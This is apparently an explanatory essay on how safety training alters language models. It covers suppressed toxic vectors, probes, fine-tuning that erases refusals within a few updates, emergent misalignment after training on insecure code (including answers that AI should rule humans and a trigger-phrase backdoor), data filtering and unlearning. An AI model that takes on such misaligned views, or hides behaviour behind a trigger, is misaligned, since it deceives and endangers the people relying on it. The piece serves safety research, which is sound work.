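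Deeper training makes a model stop more harmful replies, but not all of them. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a Gemma 2 model that had learned to refuse partway through a reply. After 500 tokens of harmful text, it refused in 47% to 61% of cases on four test sets, compared with less than 2% for the original model.

Another approach has the model assess the request before it replies. *ShallowDefend* (2026) finds that the difference between trained and untrained models is spread over a written assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a large difference throughout the reply on safety prompts and very little on general ones. Protection may therefore not need to reach every token if the model first makes a sound decision. However, both papers measure how much training changes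 the model at each token, which doesn't show whether the change makes the reply safer.

### How few tokens reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also leaves most of the starting model's token probabilities almost unchanged. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) took solutions written by trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B and compared the trained and base models' probabilities at every token. One training recipe, SimpleRL, left more than 98% of positions almost unchanged. The other, DAPO, which uses no KL penalty, changed more positions but still left over 83% almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed far more positions.

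The researchers then let one model write, but replaced its choice with the other model's wherever the two disagreed strongly. The table gives results on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems.

| Recipe | Trained tokens put into base model's text | Base accuracy, before → after | Base tokens put into trained model's text | Trained accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | 3.9% | 8% → over 25% | 5.0% | 26% → under 8.3% |
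| DAPO | 7.8% | 8% → over 44% | 10.1% | 45% → under 8.5% |

Replacing about 30 tokens per solution erased all of SimpleRL's gains. Most of the replacements looked reasonable to a human reader, but each one shifted the model's reasoning slightly. Even where the two models' predictions differed sharply, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time, as we would expect if training mostly raises the probability of tokens the base model already ranks highly.

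The base model could not have made these improvements alone, because the program used the trained model to determine where to step in and what to write. The experiments cover mathematics and science questions, so they can't establish that safety training is equally sparse. But they make it easier to see how a model's behaviour can change completely while most of what it learned earlier stays in use.

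### What remains inside the network

Researchers can also look for suppressed behaviour in a model's weights and activations, the numbers that the network computes as it reads a text. An early and very detailed example is Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, which studied toxic language in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. Some layers of such a network add up stored vectors:

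output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

The vectors v are fixed weights, and the multipliers m depend on the text so far. Lee and colleagues found vectors that raise the probability of insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of them during generation lowered the average toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to between 0.245 and 0.305, depending on the vector. The vectors therefore contributed to the behaviour.

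They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, and it stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic vectors hardly changed. Instead, many tiny changes across the network shifted its activations, which made the multipliers on those vectors smaller. Because the vectors were still in the model, the researchers could make it toxic again by reactivating them.

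A larger set of experiments suggests that such bypassing is common. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on artificial sequences with two hidden variables. They then post-trained the networks on a task that depended on only one of the variables and examined what happened to the other.

After supervised fine-tuning, the part of the second variable that helps predict the next token could still be read from the activations 98% as well as before, but the network's decisions responded to that variable only 15% as strongly. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at the usual strength kept the decisions sensitive to the variable, because the penalty preserves the starting model's preferences among equally rewarded answers. Without the penalty, the small networks stopped using the variable, although most of the information remained.

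The researchers erased information by training for 50,000 steps with very strong weight decay, a setting that keeps shrinking weights unless training on the task maintains them. The part of the variable that neither the reward nor next-token prediction needed became almost unreadable, falling to between 0.1% and 1.2% of its original level in the supervised runs. Ordinary post-training erased far less. In three pairs of released Qwen models with up to 4 billion parameters, similar information also stayed readable after post-training, though the test again used artificial sequences.

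### Readable information and ready behaviour

A probe is a small classifier that reads information from a network's activations. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a reply, then trained probes on the activations at that marker to classify the reply as harmful or not. The probes were right more than 99.5% of the time, even while the model went on writing harmful text.

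This result concerns the model's ability to recognise harm, and recognising something is easier than producing it. A model could identify instructions for a weapon but be unable to write any that work. Some of what a probe finds is also a summary of the text the model is reading, and that summary would be there whether or not the model had a suppressed tendency to write such text.

Information can also be present but hard to use. In the experiments with two hidden variables, post-training sometimes reduced the second variable's share of the activity about two-hundredfold. A probe could still read the variable well, but when the researchers gave a new output layer a fixed amount of training to use it, the layer learned no better than it would have on an untrained network.

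Better evidence comes from changing the network and watching its output, as Lee and colleagues did with the toxic vectors, or from retraining it and measuring how quickly the behaviour returns. Probes still have a practical use. Zhang and colleagues stopped a reply whenever their probe detected harm. This left the behaviour in the network but blocked nearly all harmful continuations with few false alarms, and they report that it kept working after further fine-tuning.

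### What further training brings back

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, trained small networks to predict labels in short sequences. At first, a quarter of the sequences followed a more complex rule than the rest. After another 20,000 training steps without any of these sequences, the networks predicted as if the complex rule applied to about one in 25 million sequences, instead of one in four. Anyone who looked only at the outputs would have concluded that the networks had lost the rule.

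The evidence for the rule could still be read from the activations, and the old response came back within 200 to 600 steps when the original training resumed. How much of that speed comes from a surviving trace depends on how fast a network that had never seen the rule would learn it.

Fine-tuning can undo safety training even faster. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on harmful examples, six updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Six updates are too few to teach a model how to answer hundreds of different requests. The updates mainly changed the first few tokens of its answers, and the rest came from what the model already knew.

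Fine-tuning on harmless data gives even clearer evidence, because nothing in the data could have taught the harmful content. After training on summaries of everyday conversations, the same model gave harmful answers to 23.4% of the requests. Gemma's rate rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%, so the effect varies greatly between models.

Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service can limit this. Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the first five tokens of a reply during fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the Llama model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with the penalty and 88.9% without it. The model also learned to summarise almost as well with the penalty as without it. The penalty doesn't protect models whose weights people can download, because they can train without it.

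Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models have "elasticity", a general tendency to return to their earlier state. In one experiment, they trained models on different numbers of positive film reviews and then on a smaller number of negative ones. The models trained on the most positive reviews were the quickest to lose their positive slant. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. A similar experiment with safe and unsafe answers gave the same pattern.

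They argue that because a model is trained on vastly more pretraining text than alignment data, new training weakens its fit to the alignment data far more than its fit to the pretraining text. The 1 − p rule offers a simpler explanation for part of the result. A model trained heavily on positive reviews gives negative words a very low probability, so the first negative reviews cause especially large updates. Neither explanation implies that a model reverts by itself, since every reversal in these experiments required new training.

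### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training sometimes brings out bad behaviour that the training data never demonstrated. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should rule over humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave essentially none. The rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions. An open 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model reached about 5% on the selected questions.

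The control experiments rule out some simple explanations. Training on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. The flawed code alone was not the cause either, because the effect nearly vanished when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did so far more often than the insecure-code model but gave fewer misaligned answers to the open questions, so a weaker tendency to refuse does not fully explain the effect.

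One explanation is that a model treats its training examples as evidence about what kind of character it is playing. Suppose the odds that the character is malicious rather than helpful start at 1 to 999, and a malicious character is twice as likely to produce each example of secretly flawed code. Ten examples multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes the two characters about equally likely. In the classroom version, a helpful teacher would write the same code, so the examples don't change the odds. Real training does not follow Bayes' rule this neatly, but the explanation accounts for the result of the classroom version, which is the most important control.

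In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI identified a pattern of activity that grew stronger in misaligned models. In pretraining text, the pattern was most active in quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Training misaligned models on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored normal behaviour.

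Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) emphasise a different cause in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They found that a general change toward bad behaviour fits the narrow training data more efficiently than a change confined to one subject, so training tends to produce the general change first. The two explanations are compatible, because a character the model already knows from pretraining could be what makes the general change easy to learn.

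Ordinary tests can also miss such a model. In another version of the experiment by Betley and colleagues, the model wrote insecure code and gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase.

### Keeping knowledge out with data filtering

Developers can avoid much of this problem for dangerous knowledge by keeping the model from ever learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material relevant to biological weapons from the training text, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on it from scratch. They flagged suspicious documents using a list of technical terms, then used a classifier to choose which of those to drop.

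The filtered models scored close to random guessing on a test of hazardous biology and showed no measurable loss in unrelated subjects. They also resisted relearning the missing subject during further training on it, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Methods applied after pretraining stopped working after less than a tenth as much training. This is the strongest published resistance to retraining among the approaches in this section, although any model would eventually learn the subject from enough new text about it.

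Filtering used less than 1% of the computation for training. But if a developer overlooks a subject or changes its mind about what to filter, it has to pretrain the model again, which takes far more computation. The researchers also found that filtered models could still use hazardous information that appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool, so filtering protects least when a model can look things up.

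### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model. Most methods train the model to give wrong or empty answers on the unwanted subject while keeping its answers on other subjects the same. A few steps of fine-tuning can usually bring the knowledge back.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested an idealised case of unlearning in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model to imitate another model that had never seen the unwanted material. The two gave nearly the same outputs, but the imitator relearned the material much faster. Testing outputs alone therefore cannot prove that unlearning has worked, because models that behave alike can differ in how much of the unwanted ability remains.

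The researchers solved this by training a new network, the student, to copy the outputs of the unlearned model, its teacher. The student starts with random weights and learns only from those outputs, which no longer cover the unlearned subject, so it acquires the visible behaviour without the hidden ability. To save computation, the researchers also tried starting with a copy of the teacher, damaged by adding random noise to its weights. More noise removes more of the hidden ability, but repairing the student then takes more computation.

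At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60% to 80% of the computation of such a training run and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Those figures come from small models on artificial language and arithmetic tasks. The method also made unlearning more robust on a standard test of hazardous knowledge. For a leading commercial model, however, even 60% of the computation of a pretraining run would be very expensive.

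### Why falsehood and rudeness resist filtering

Specialised knowledge is well suited to filtering from training data for three reasons. It is concentrated in a small share of documents, its distinctive vocabulary makes it easy to identify, and a model can't easily infer it from the remaining text. For example, a model won't be able to derive a protocol that took a laboratory years to develop from text on unrelated subjects.

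A false statement uses the same words as a true one, so a filter would need accurate information about every subject to tell them apart. Even a perfect filter would not stop a model from guessing at facts missing from its training data, such as a stranger's birthday. Removing obscure but accurate documents could produce more false answers, because the model would have more facts to guess at.

Rudeness is easier to recognise but far too common to remove completely. At the rates Mendu and colleagues measured, a filter like theirs would miss about 8.6 million toxic pages in every billion raw web pages. Insults also require no special knowledge. A model that can use the words "useless" and "you" can combine them into an insult, and a few rude lines in a conversation give it enough of a pattern to follow.

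Removing all such text might also do harm, since a model never trained on abusive text may be worse at recognising abuse in a user's message. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tested a related idea by pretraining small Olmo models with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Up to a point, models trained on more of it represented toxicity more distinctly in their activations, and methods for steering them away from toxic language worked better.
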